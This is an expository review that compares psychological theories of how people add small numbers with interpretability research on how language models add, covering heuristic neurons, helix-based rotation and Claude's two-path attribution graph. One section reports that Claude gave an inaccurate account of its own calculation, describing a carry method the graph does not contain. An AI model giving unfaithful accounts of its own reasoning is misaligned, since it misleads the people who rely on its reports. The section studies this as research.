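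Mark Ashcraft and John Battaglia proposed in 1978 that people search a mental addition table, starting at 0 + 0 and moving outwards along the rows and columns to the answer, so larger sums take longer. The square of the sum best predicted their participants' response times, so the researchers suggested that the table is stretched at the larger end. Ashcraft and Mary Hamann later put more emphasis on practice, arguing that children meet small sums more often and so form stronger links between those sums and their answers.

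In Jamie Campbell's network-interference model, published in 1995, the delay comes from competition. A problem activates its own entry in memory and also every similar entry. The entries inhibit one another, and the first to reach a threshold supplies the answer. Two entries are similar if they share a number, as 3 + 4 and 3 + 5 do, or if their answers are close in size. The model measures closeness with the formula

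log[L / (L − S)],

where L is the larger answer and S the smaller. With natural logarithms, answers of 4 and 5 have a similarity of 1.6, while 14 and 15 have a similarity of 2.7. Large answers are therefore harder to tell apart, much like large numbers in the comparison tasks described earlier. They compete more, and the right one takes longer to win.

Competition also explains many errors. *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* (Prado, Lu and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of 8 × 6, which people may associate with 56 as well as 48. Someone who answers 56 may have recalled the neighbouring fact 8 × 7 = 56, whereas miscounting by one would more naturally give 47 or 49. But a person adding up eights could also reach 56 by adding one eight too many, so the error alone does not prove retrieval.

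Better evidence comes from interference between operations. Practising 3 × 4 makes people slower on 3 + 4 for a while, perhaps because strengthening one fact suppresses the other. Practising rules such as n × 1 = n does not slow the matching additions. Campbell and his colleagues found the slowdown in Canadian adults but not in Chinese adults solving small sums with two different numbers. They suggested that the Chinese participants might have used fast procedures, but differences in how the two groups had learned their tables could also explain the result.

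### How practice changes the strategy

Robert Siegler and Jeff Shrager's 1984 model describes how a child might move from counting to retrieval. Each problem has links of different strengths to several possible answers. The child first tries to retrieve an answer and accepts it if its link is stronger than a confidence threshold. After a limited number of failed attempts, the child switches to another strategy, such as counting. Most of the strength for 4 + 1 may be in its link to 5, so retrieval usually succeeds, while 4 + 5 may have weaker links to 8, 9 and 10.

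Each time a child answers a problem, the link in memory between the problem and that answer gets stronger, whether the child counted or remembered it and whether or not it is right. Practice at counting therefore gradually makes counting unnecessary. Children take longer to memorize larger sums because they meet them less often and miscount them more often, which strengthens links to wrong answers. In simulations, the model came to rely on retrieving answers from memory, especially for the smallest sums.

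Gordon Logan's instance theory, from 1988, has memory and calculation race each other. Each time a person solves a problem, they store a new trace of it, and the next time all the traces compete with the calculation to deliver the answer. Let F(t) be the probability that one trace delivers it within time t. With n independent traces, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − [1 − F(t)]ⁿ.

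If a single memory trace has a 10% chance of producing the answer before the calculation finishes, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 traces will. Practice can therefore replace calculation with recall by adding traces, even if neither the calculation nor any single trace gets faster. Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021) describe this as one way to model the shift from counting to memory that all retrieval theories of addition assume.

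Logan and Stuart Klapp tested the theory with alphabet arithmetic, in which A + 5 = F because F is five letters after A. Adults have no stored answers to such problems, so they must first count through the letters, as children do with numbers. Researchers can follow the change in strategy over days instead of years. But people practise moving from one letter or number to the next as well as solving whole problems, and that could make the counting itself faster.

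### Counting too fast to notice

Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, proposed that adults still count when they solve the smallest sums. They analysed the response times of 92 adults who solved each of the 16 sums from 1 + 1 to 4 + 4 six times. For sums of two different numbers, response times rose almost perfectly in line with the sum, by 20 ms per unit. They thought that differences in how often people meet each problem could not easily explain this. In reading experiments, people recognise a word only about 15 ms faster than another when it is 50 times as common, but 2 + 4 took over 90 ms longer than 2 + 1, even though adults have met both many times.

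*Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* (Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2016) extended the experiment to all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, with 90 adults. It also described a possible counting procedure. To solve 3 + 2, a person represents the 3 as three items and matches them in turn to 1, 2 and 3 in a stored number sequence. The person then represents the 2 as two items and matches them to 4 and 5, and the last number reached is the answer. In this procedure, each step takes only a few tens of milliseconds and the person is aware only of the 5, so it feels like remembering the answer.

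The procedure works only if a person can hold each number in a single focus of attention, which can hold about four items according to other research. Uittenhove and colleagues therefore predicted a clear problem-size effect for numbers up to 4 and a different pattern above that. They focused on 51 participants who later said that they had retrieved the answers to all the sums of two different numbers up to 4, and to at least 97% of all sums up to 10. In this group, times rose by 46 ms per unit for the smallest sums, but did not rise for sums from 7 to 10 with one number above 4 and neither equal to 1.

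### The dispute over which sums to exclude

Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, reanalysed these results and defended retrieval. Under the proposed counting procedure, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both take five steps, but the 51 participants solved 1 + 4 faster by 48 ms, averaged over both orders of the numbers. This is evidence against counting out both numbers from 1, but weaker evidence against fast counting in general, because counting up from the larger number takes one step for 1 + 4 and two for 2 + 3. Chen and Campbell point out that children normally move on to this more efficient method, so it would be strange for adults to have automated the earlier one.

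They also ran Campbell's network model on the 12 smallest sums with two different numbers. The model's retrieval times correlated at 0.96 with the participants' times. The sum of the two numbers alone correlated with the participants' times at 0.95, so it is hard to use these data to distinguish interference from counting. The model also failed to reproduce people's generally faster answers to sums that include a 1.

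The boundary at 4 could better distinguish counting from interference, because only counting predicts it. Whether the boundary exists depends on which sums the analysis includes. All the slopes below come from the 2016 experiment and exclude ties.

| Sums included | Extra time per unit of the sum |
|---|---|
| Both numbers 4 or less | 46 ms |
| One number above 4, neither equal to 1, sum from 7 to 10 | −5 ms |
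| The same, but without sums to 10 | 1 ms |
| Neither number equal to 1, sum from 5 to 8 | 45 ms |

The last row, from Chen and Campbell, covers sums on both sides of the supposed boundary, such as 3 + 4 and 3 + 5, and the times rise in a nearly straight line. They leave out sums that equal 10 because studies have long found that people solve these unusually fast and use them as intermediate steps, turning 4 + 7 into 7 + 3 + 1. They also leave out sums that equal 9 because these might benefit from being close to 10.

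Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, object that these exclusions remove the evidence for the boundary. They argue that if being close to 10 helped with problems that add up to 9, it should also help with those that add up to 11, but participants were much slower on those. They also find the boundary in sums that include a 1, where times rose by 28 ms per unit up to 4 + 1 and by only 7 ms per unit beyond it. Campbell's model wrongly predicts a similar problem-size effect on both sides of the boundary.

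Chen and Campbell have independent reasons for leaving out sums to 10, but the table shows that this barely changes the slope. Their case therefore depends on also leaving out sums to 9, and they give only a tentative reason for that. However, they found no dip at 9 in 100 participants from their own earlier experiments, who took 775 ms on sums to 8 and 784 ms on sums to 9. The flat stretch in the 2016 data may therefore be specific to the 2016 group.

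Experiments on practice avoid the question of exclusions. If people count from 4 to 7 to solve 4 + 3, they pass through 5 and 6, so practising 4 + 3 should also make them faster at 4 + 2. This happens in alphabet arithmetic, where practising B + 3 speeds up B + 2. In *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition*, Campbell and Chen ran the equivalent test on ordinary sums in three experiments with 108 participants and found no such benefit. In other experiments, practising some sums with a 0 did speed up other sums with a 0, as expected if people apply the rule n + 0 = n.

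People get faster at a sum such as 3 + 1 when they see it again, but practising other sums with a 1 doesn't help. If adults already counted as fast as they could, repeating the sum wouldn't make them faster either. This pattern is the best evidence for separate stored facts, and the 2020 rejoinder does not address it. The developmental psychologist Arthur Baroody nevertheless argues in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)* that the evidence for fact recall is open to other interpretations.

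### Following the calculation as it happens

A response time shows only when a calculation ends. In *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017) tried to observe the earlier stages. Thirty adults solved single-digit additions and subtractions on a tablet by sliding a finger to the answer on a line from 0 to 10. The problem appeared for a quarter of a second once the finger was moving, so people had to work out the answer while moving it. The researchers calculated where the finger was heading at each moment.

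The finger first headed towards the larger number, even when it came second, and then turned gradually towards the answer. On 9 − 8, it started on the same path as for 9 − 0, then left the average path for 9 − 1, then the one for 9 − 2, and so on. Each extra unit to subtract delayed the separation by about 60 ms, compared with about 52 ms per unit for additions to 5. Total movement time for additions rose by only 21 to 26 ms per unit of the smaller number, close to the 20 ms that Groen and Parkman had found.

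Pinheiro-Chagas and colleagues take this as evidence that people start at the larger number and move along a mental number line in quick jumps. A retrieval theory can explain the larger number's head start if people store only one order of each sum, such as 7 + 2, and mentally rearrange 2 + 7 to match. The gradual turn is harder to explain with retrieval, since a network that settles on one fact would not need to pass through the numbers in between. The researchers mention one version that would work, in which people look up the row for 6 and search through 6 + 1 and 6 + 2 until they find 6 + 3. This search has the same steps as counting, but the person steps through stored sums instead of positions on a number line.

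But having to answer by pointing at a line may itself encourage people to treat numbers as positions. The similar movement times make this less of a concern but don't rule it out. The results also support counting up from the larger number, whereas Uittenhove and colleagues propose counting out both numbers. Other evidence for movement along a number line is mixed. An earlier experiment found that people solve additions faster when the second number appears on the right, and subtractions faster when it appears on the left. *Not toeing the number line for simple arithmetic* (Campbell, Chen and Azhar, 2021) found an advantage for the right in both operations, and only when additions and subtractions were mixed together.

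*Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues, 2023) describes an fMRI study that compared children, who still count, with adults. The 128 participants were children aged 8–9, 11–12 and 14–15, and adults. They solved sums up to 10 in the scanner and pressed a button when they had the answer. The researchers excluded ties (such as 3 + 3) and problems that add up to 10, then looked for brain regions where activity rose with the sum. In the youngest group, they found three: the left intraparietal sulcus, the medial prefrontal cortex and the right insula.

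If children count to solve sums that adults answer from memory, the problem-size effect should depend on different brain regions in adults than in children. If adults still count, it should depend on the same regions as in children, but only for numbers up to 4. Among participants over 10, activity in all three regions rose with the sum when both numbers were 4 or less, but did not rise reliably when one of the numbers was 5 or more. For the smallest sums, the link between activity and the sum became stronger with age in the left intraparietal sulcus and the left caudate, although the effect on response times became smaller. The left caudate is part of a system involved in learning procedures.

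Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues argue that interference should weaken as people get better at arithmetic, so a retrieval theory can't easily explain growing brain activity. But perhaps half of all 8- and 9-year-olds no longer clearly count, so the regions found in that group could partly reflect retrieval. The researchers reply that the children's response times rose steeply with the smaller number, which suggests that most were counting. The difference between smaller and larger numbers was also modest. When the researchers compared the two slopes directly in adults, only one of the three regions differed significantly. Detecting an effect for one set of sums but not another is weak evidence of two mechanisms.

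The response times in the same study do not show the boundary clearly. When adults answered aloud, their times rose by 59 ms per unit for numbers up to 4 and by 67 ms for sums with a larger number. This analysis kept sums to 9, so it avoids the main objection to Chen and Campbell's. However, it also kept sums with a 1, which are fast. In the larger-number set, the only sums to 6 are 5 + 1 and 1 + 5, while most sums to 9 have no 1. This may have made the slope for that set steeper.

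Newer work is also split between the two positions. Andras and Macizo (2025), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, tested 61 first and sixth graders. By sixth grade, the problem-size effect had disappeared for ties but remained for other sums, including those with numbers above 4. They conclude that retrieval explains this better than automated counting does. The result is evidence against a boundary at 4, but children who still count on some trials could also produce a problem-size effect on both sides of it.

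*A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) combines the theories. In this model, practice strengthens memory and speeds up each step of counting, and the model uses whichever strategy it expects to be faster. The researchers tested it on adults who learned alphabet arithmetic for three weeks. Like the adults, the model memorised larger problems earlier than smaller ones, which makes sense if retrieval saves more time when there is more to count. Neither strategy had fully replaced the other by the end. The simulation shows that both kinds of learning can happen together in a task where everyone agrees that people begin by counting, but it does not show how adults solve sums such as 4 + 3.

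### What people say about their own strategies

Asking adults how they solved 3 + 2 can't show whether they remembered the 5 or counted to it without noticing, because under both theories they will say "I just knew it." We have better reason to believe someone who says they turned 4 + 7 into 7 + 3 + 1, because they are describing steps that they noticed.

How researchers ask also affects the percentage of sums that adults say they retrieve from memory. Kirk and Ashcraft found in 2001 that the instructions participants received affected the strategies they reported. The instructions may have changed only how people described their strategies, in which case the reports are unreliable. Or they may have changed how people solved the sums, in which case the reports may be accurate but do not show what people would otherwise have done.

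Uittenhove and colleagues tried to avoid influencing their participants by collecting strategy reports in a separate session, after the timed trials. But by then the participants had solved every sum six times, and Chen and Campbell note that people report more retrieval as they repeat problems. Someone who remembered 3 + 4 in the final session may have worked it out in the first. A few such slow trials could produce a problem-size effect in people classed as retrievers, much as Groen and Parkman suggested in 1972. Asking after every trial would match reports to times more closely, but could change the strategies people use.

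Adults educated in China report solving single-digit multiplications almost entirely from memory, while North Americans report a mixture of memory and calculation. To test this, Prado and colleagues scanned the brains of 27 Chinese and 26 American adults while they judged whether answers to multiplications were right. As problems got larger, activity increased more in the Chinese group in regions that process the sounds of words, and more in the American group in the right intraparietal sulcus, which the researchers associate with calculation. The two groups may therefore be slower on larger problems for different reasons.

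Researchers on both sides accept that adults use several strategies, and that the mix depends on the sum, the person and how much they have practised. For 7 + 8, the first column of 47 + 38, one adult may remember 15 and another may work it out as 7 + 3 + 5. The next column includes 4 + 3, and it is still unclear whether adults remember that answer or count to it. Because there is no single human method for even these two sums, we can only compare a language model with particular human strategies, sum by sum.

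## How a language model answers a simple sum in one pass

To answer "47 + 38 =" in a single forward pass, a model has to bring information about 47, 38 and the plus sign together at the equals sign. Researchers largely agree on how the information gets there. They have described what happens next as a collection of heuristics, a rotation, or two parallel paths.

### How the numbers reach the last position

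Stolfo and colleagues gave the first causal account in 2023. They asked GPT-J, a 28-layer model, questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and patched the output of each attention and MLP module at each token position. The first-layer MLP had a large effect at the positions of the two numbers, as did attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last position. Information about the operator took much the same route.

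This suggests that attention brings the numbers together and the MLPs then add them. Stolfo and colleagues found support for this using pairs of questions with different numbers but the same result. Attention still mattered most in the same layers, so it carries information about the numbers themselves. The MLPs around layer 20 mattered far less than before, so they add mainly information about the result. Three other models showed the same pattern.

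*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced this route through individual attention heads in Llama 3 8B. One head attends to the first number, one to the operator and one to the second number. The model did just as well when the researchers blocked information from earlier in the text from reaching those three positions. Each head therefore copies information about only one token, so the model has to combine 47 and 38 at the last position.

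In April 2026, Baeumel and colleagues used early decoding to get an interim prediction after every module of GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer model from 2022, as it answered sums. For sums with answers below 100, such as 47 + 38, the correct answer began to appear around layer 26 and was the top prediction by about layer 34. For larger sums, it appeared around layers 35 to 40 and became the top prediction only in the last layer. Their interim predictions were already about the right size at layer 28, so the model seems to compute a rough answer before an exact one.

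Early decoding also detected the numbers as they moved to the last position. The first number was the top prediction after some attention module in 49% of the larger sums, and the second number in 45%, but usually only one of the two appeared. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model treats one number as the input to a function and gradually transforms the other into the result. But the missing number may be present in a form that early decoding can't detect, such as the helix.

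### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models add by combining many partial rules, each belonging to a single neuron, rather than by following an algorithm or remembering problems from their training data.

An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. Each one responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector back to it. If hₙ is the strength of neuron n's response and vₙ is its vector, the output of the layer is

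m = Σ hₙvₙ.

A neuron's vector can raise the raw scores of particular answers. For example, one neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B responds strongly to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

Nikankin and colleagues first used probes to find where the answer becomes readable in Llama 3 8B, which is at the last position from layer 16 onwards. To find the neurons that matter, they then patched the neurons in those layers one at a time and kept the 200 with the largest effect in each layer, about 1.5% of the layer's neurons. This gave them 3,200 neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations.

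Next, they compared each neuron with a list of candidate rules. Some rules concern a range, like the one from 150 to 180. Others concern a remainder, a digit in a particular place, or whether the two numbers are equal. If a rule applied to 500 problems, for example, they took the 500 problems that activated the neuron most and counted how many fit the rule. If more than 60% did, they considered it a match. They found that 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule, and they could see no clear pattern in the rest.

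The threshold is fairly lenient, and each neuron could match any of many rules. The 91% therefore shows that most of these neurons roughly follow simple rules, but the rules don't fully describe them.

A made-up example shows how partial rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose three neurons respond to 47 + 38. One raises the scores of numbers from 70 to 100, another raises those of numbers ending in 5, and the third raises those of numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Several numbers get two of these boosts, including 75, 81 and 95, but only 85 gets all three. The real model has many more neurons, and each makes only a small contribution.

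To measure how much of the model's behaviour the circuit explains, Nikankin and colleagues set everything outside it to its average activity. They then compared the raw score of the correct answer with the highest score of any token. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is a model with every component set to its average and 1 is the intact model. Keeping only the 200 chosen neurons in each of the later MLP layers also gave a high score. The correct answer can score almost as high as the top token without being the model's output, so 0.96 is not the share of problems the circuit gets right.

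The researchers also switched off all the neurons that matched one rule. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and generally fell less on other problems. The model could still solve most of the affected problems because neurons for other rules also boosted the right answer. In a second experiment, the researchers switched off some of the neurons for all the rules that applied to a particular problem. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

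When Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons' combined boost to the right answer was slightly smaller. The failures therefore seem to come from weak or unreliable rules rather than from too few rules covering the problem. For instance, a neuron for even numbers may fail to respond to some of them.

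### The same neurons for digits, words and code

If these neurons do arithmetic, they should also be active when the same sum appears in another form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026) tested this in three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model the same calculations in three formats: plain arithmetic, word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, then looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three.

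The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as the researchers included lower-ranked ones. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons alone could reproduce nearly all of the late MLP layers' effect. Performance dropped quickly when the shared neurons were removed, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues also took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit in every format and that a failure means the circuit is in the wrong state.

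The transfer doesn't fully support this conclusion. By the later layers, these neurons carry information about the answer, so copying their activity from a successful run partly amounts to supplying the right answer. The experiment shows that the shared neurons can deliver an answer in either format, but not what went wrong before the information reached them. For example, the model might have misread the word problem.

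The early stages seem to differ between formats. In 2025, Siddarth Mamidanna and colleagues found that a small set of attention connections was enough for plain sums but failed on word problems and code. Naganna and colleagues left attention and the earlier layers intact, so their result applies only to the last part of the process.

The three formats largely share the same neurons, but a shared neuron's role is often similar rather than identical across them. Naganna and colleagues sorted the rules that neurons follow into families, such as "range of the result" or "digit pattern in an operand", and one neuron could belong to several. In Llama 3 8B, only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats, and the average across the four operations was 30.6%. For addition, however, a neuron's families in any two formats overlapped by 0.83 on average, on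 a scale from 0 to 1.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that a model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle of the number helix, an approach known as the Clock algorithm. Neel Nanda and colleagues first described it in 2023, in one-layer transformers they had trained on modular addition. In modular addition, numbers start again after reaching a limit, just as five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

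The last digit of an ordinary sum starts again in this way, although the sum itself doesn't. On the period-10 circle, the angles for 47 and 38 are 252° and 288°, which add to 540°. That is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5, so the sum ends in 5. The other circles provide the rest of the information about the sum.

| Period | Angle of 47 | Angle of 38 | Total, without full turns | What this shows about the sum |
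|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | 85 or close to it |

The model stores coordinates rather than angles, which makes this harder than it looks. If it simply added the coordinates of 47 and 38 on the period-10 circle, it would get (0, −1.90). That point lies in the direction of 270°, the average of the two angles instead of their total. To get the total, it needs to multiply coordinates:

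cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

For θ = 252° and φ = 288°, this is (−0.31)(0.31) − (−0.95)(−0.95), or about −1. The matching formula for the sine gives 0, so the result is the point (−1, 0), which is the position of 5.

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for these stages in GPT-J. They found that a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert this into scores for possible answers. Using a different method on the same model, Stolfo and colleagues had also found that information about the result becomes prominent around layer 19.

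The best evidence for the Clock algorithm comes from patching. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity at the last position with a nine-term helix for the sum. At some layers, this preserved the answer better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. When they set all but about 1% of GPT-J's neurons to their average activity, the model still solved 80% of the test problems. They then replaced the input to each neuron in that 1% with a formula made of waves in a, b and a + b, using the helix's four periods. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

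The remaining quarter is unexplained, and so is the central step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use identities like the one above, but they could not isolate the multiplication. Researchers have found a rival "Pizza" algorithm in some one-layer models, in which the MLP converts a wave based on half the total angle into one based on the whole angle. The Clock algorithm also explains Llama 3.1 8B least well of the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested, although Llama was the most accurate. The helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama, which solved 98.0% of the test sums, than in GPT-J, which solved 80.5%.

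### Two paths for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues used an attribution graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, solves 36 + 59. The graph shows two main parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit.

On the path for size, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the path for the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, which responds to that pair of endings and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

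To label the features, the researchers recorded each one's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On a grid of these sums, a feature that depends on the approximate sum appears as a diagonal band. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as evenly spaced dots. The labels are therefore based on many sums, although each graph traces the calculation for only one.

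The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995, the year of publication. When Anthropic's researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead of 1995, as expected if the last digit comes from 9 + 9. This is good evidence that the lookup helps determine the year Claude predicts. It also goes further than the Llama experiments, because the citation contains no explicit addition problem.

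### Three mechanisms or one

Nikankin and colleagues say that models add without an algorithm, but Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they use one. Much of this apparent contradiction arises because Nikankin and colleagues looked at which problems activate each neuron, while Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at the representation that those neurons take as input.

If a neuron takes as input a wave with a period of 10 in the sum and responds only near the wave's peak, it will respond to sums with one particular last digit. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a rule such as "the result ends in 5". With a period of 100, the neuron will respond to a run of neighbouring sums, and they would classify it as a range rule. Claude's features for sums that end in 5 and sums near 92 fit these two descriptions. Nikankin and colleagues accept that some heuristics rely on wave-like features, but consider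 those features only part of the mechanism.

The rules that neurons follow in Llama 3 8B are also compatible with a stage in which the model produces its answer from a sum it has already represented. Naganna and colleagues classified shared addition neurons on plain arithmetic and found 808 that matched a digit pattern in the result and 222 that matched one in an operand. Rules about remainders and ranges also concerned the result more often than the operands. We would expect this if many late neurons respond to the sum itself, but it doesn't show that the model represents the sum as a helix.

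Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons share a common representation of the sum. In the Clock algorithm, the model builds one representation of the sum that later components read from, whereas in a bag of heuristics, the rules can contribute independently and in any order. Some neurons fit the Clock algorithm poorly. For example, one subtraction neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to results that are multiples of 8, but none of the helix's four circles has a period of 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods working together.

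| Account | Main model | How much it explains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | The circuit scores 0.96 out of 1, and 91% of its top neurons match a rule | What the other 9% do, and how the model computes the features that the rules use |
| Clock algorithm (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J | Wave formulas for the top neurons keep about 75% of their performance | How the MLPs combine the angles, and why the fit is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B |
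| Two paths (Ameisen and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A graph for each problem, with no overall percentage for addition | What the error nodes contain, and why attention moves the information it does |

These percentages measure different things, so we can't use them to decide which account is best. For GPT-J, the heuristics and the Clock algorithm probably describe the same process at different levels of detail, since both groups found their pattern in that model. This is less certain for Llama. For Claude, the resemblance is only an analogy, because the graph doesn't show whether its features come from a helix.

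### Claude's explanation of its own addition

Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude what 36 + 59 is and then how it got the answer. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the school method, but the graph for this longer prompt contained the same two paths as before. Claude's explanation was partly right, because Claude does combine the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a 5. But the graph shows no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens digits.

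Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating human explanations in its training data, most of which presumably describe the school method. It learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions, whatever internal process produced them. When Claude writes its explanation, attention gives it access to activity from the earlier pass, so information about how it added may still be available, but this kind of training doesn't require Claude to use it.

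People's reports can also be wrong, but usually because they leave steps out. If adults do count too fast to notice, those who say they just knew the answer are omitting the counting. Claude instead described steps that the graph doesn't contain. Its answer is more like that of someone who is asked how addition works and gives the textbook method.

The two reports also differ in reliability. People who report breaking up a sum are probably describing steps they noticed, and response times can provide some independent support. Claude produced 95 in a single pass, without writing any steps it could later describe. A model that wrote out "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before answering would have such steps to describe.

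The example covers one model and one type of problem, and a graph could miss a weak carrying mechanism. Still, the mismatch between the model's explanation and the graph is clear enough that such explanations can't be treated as evidence of how a model adds. Psychologists rely on people's reports partly because they can't inspect the calculation, but Anthropic's researchers could compare the model's report with a separate record of what happened inside it.

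### Comparison with human memory and counting

Claude's last-digit lookup is the closest match with human arithmetic. An adult who remembers 6 + 9 goes straight from the two digits to a stored answer, and the lookup feature works similarly. It responds to 6 and 9 in either order, and according to some retrieval theories, people likewise store a single entry for 6 + 9 and 9 + 6. But the feature leads only to a final 5, while the adult remembers 15. In people, similar facts also compete, causing characteristic delays and errors. The graph for 36 + 59 can't show whether the lookup features compete in the same way.

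The model's estimate of size resembles human arithmetic less closely. People can tell roughly how large a sum will be before they know the exact answer, and they represent approximate size separately from exact digits. GPT-NeoX-20B likewise had an answer of about the right size before it had the correct one. However, there is no good evidence that adults normally find the exact answer by combining an estimate with a last digit. They might use an estimate to check an answer they worked out another way.

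Other similarities are mostly in the vocabulary. Nikankin and colleagues call the neurons' rules "memorized", but a person who remembers that 7 + 8 is 15 has the answer to that problem, while a rule about results from 150 to 180 applies to thousands of problems and isn't enough to answer any of them by itself. The word "heuristic" is also misleading if it suggests a shortcut that someone chooses to use, because the model's rules all operate in the same pass and together can give an exact answer.

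These skills also develop differently. According to retrieval theories, children usually begin by counting and come to rely more on memory. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar change in Pythia-6.9B by testing versions of the model saved during training. From the earliest version that was good at arithmetic onward, removing the relevant heuristic neurons sharply reduced accuracy. The final set of neurons built up gradually, with no sign that it had replaced an earlier method.

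The Clock algorithm combines the two angles directly, without passing through the numbers in between as a person does when counting fast. This makes the two processes different, although both can be pictured as movement along a line or around a dial. In GPT-J, the helix for the sum becomes clearer over several layers, but this doesn't mean that the model passes through smaller sums. None of the three accounts includes a step that adds one at a time.

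Claude and a person could make the same mistake for different reasons. A person who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 gets 85. Claude could also get 85 if its estimate of the sum were wrong, without forgetting a carry. Its estimate of 92 leads to 95, the nearest number that ends in 5. If the estimate were 89, the nearest would be 85.

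## Carrying digits in longer sums

Claude's graph for 36 + 59 contained no carried 1. A solver doesn't need one in a two-digit sum, because an estimate and the last digit together determine the answer. A longer sum requires more information, because a carry that starts in the last column can change a digit several places to the left.

### Working from right to left

The column method deals with every carry in turn. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the two digits in column i, and cᵢ for the carry that arrives from the column to its right, with c₀ = 0. The solver works out

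Tᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ,

writes the last digit of Tᵢ in column i, and carries

cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊Tᵢ / 10⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 147 + 255, column 0 gives 7 + 5 = 12, so the solver writes 2 and carries 1. Column 1 gives 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so the solver writes 0 and again carries 1. Column 2 gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 402.

A language model writes the digits of 402 in the opposite order, from left to right. If each token holds one digit, the model must write the 4 first, even though that digit depends on a carry that starts two columns to the right, at 7 + 5. A model with three-digit tokens can write 402 as a single token, but in longer numbers a carry from a later token can still change an earlier one.

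Looking one column ahead is usually enough. A column whose two digits add up to 8 or less never passes on a carry, and one whose digits add up to 10 or more always does. If the digits add up to 9, as they do for 10 of the 100 possible pairs, the column passes on a carry only if it receives one, so the solver has to look further right.

### What a carry costs people

Both 14 + 9 and 11 + 12 make 23, but only the first needs a carry. Children and adults are slower and make more mistakes on sums that need a carry, according to *Word problems*, a review of what makes arithmetic word problems difficult. Psychologists call this the carry effect. They have found it from childhood to old age and usually attribute it to the extra load on working memory.

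Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010), in *Categorical and continuous*, measured the effect of carrying in an fMRI study. Seventeen men saw sums of one- and two-digit numbers and chose between two possible answers. After excluding one man who got a third of the sums wrong, the researchers found that response times rose by about 44 ms for each increase of 1 in the sum of the units digits, whether or not the problem needed a carry. At that rate, 27 + 48, whose units add up to 15, should take about 260 ms longer than 21 + 48, whose units add up to 9.

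Once the researchers accounted for the sum of the units, knowing whether a problem needed a carry did not significantly improve their prediction. So part, and perhaps most, of the carry effect may be the ordinary problem-size effect, because columns that produce a carry contain larger digits. The two effects are hard to separate, since the need for a carry and the sum of the units correlated at 0.86 in this set of problems.

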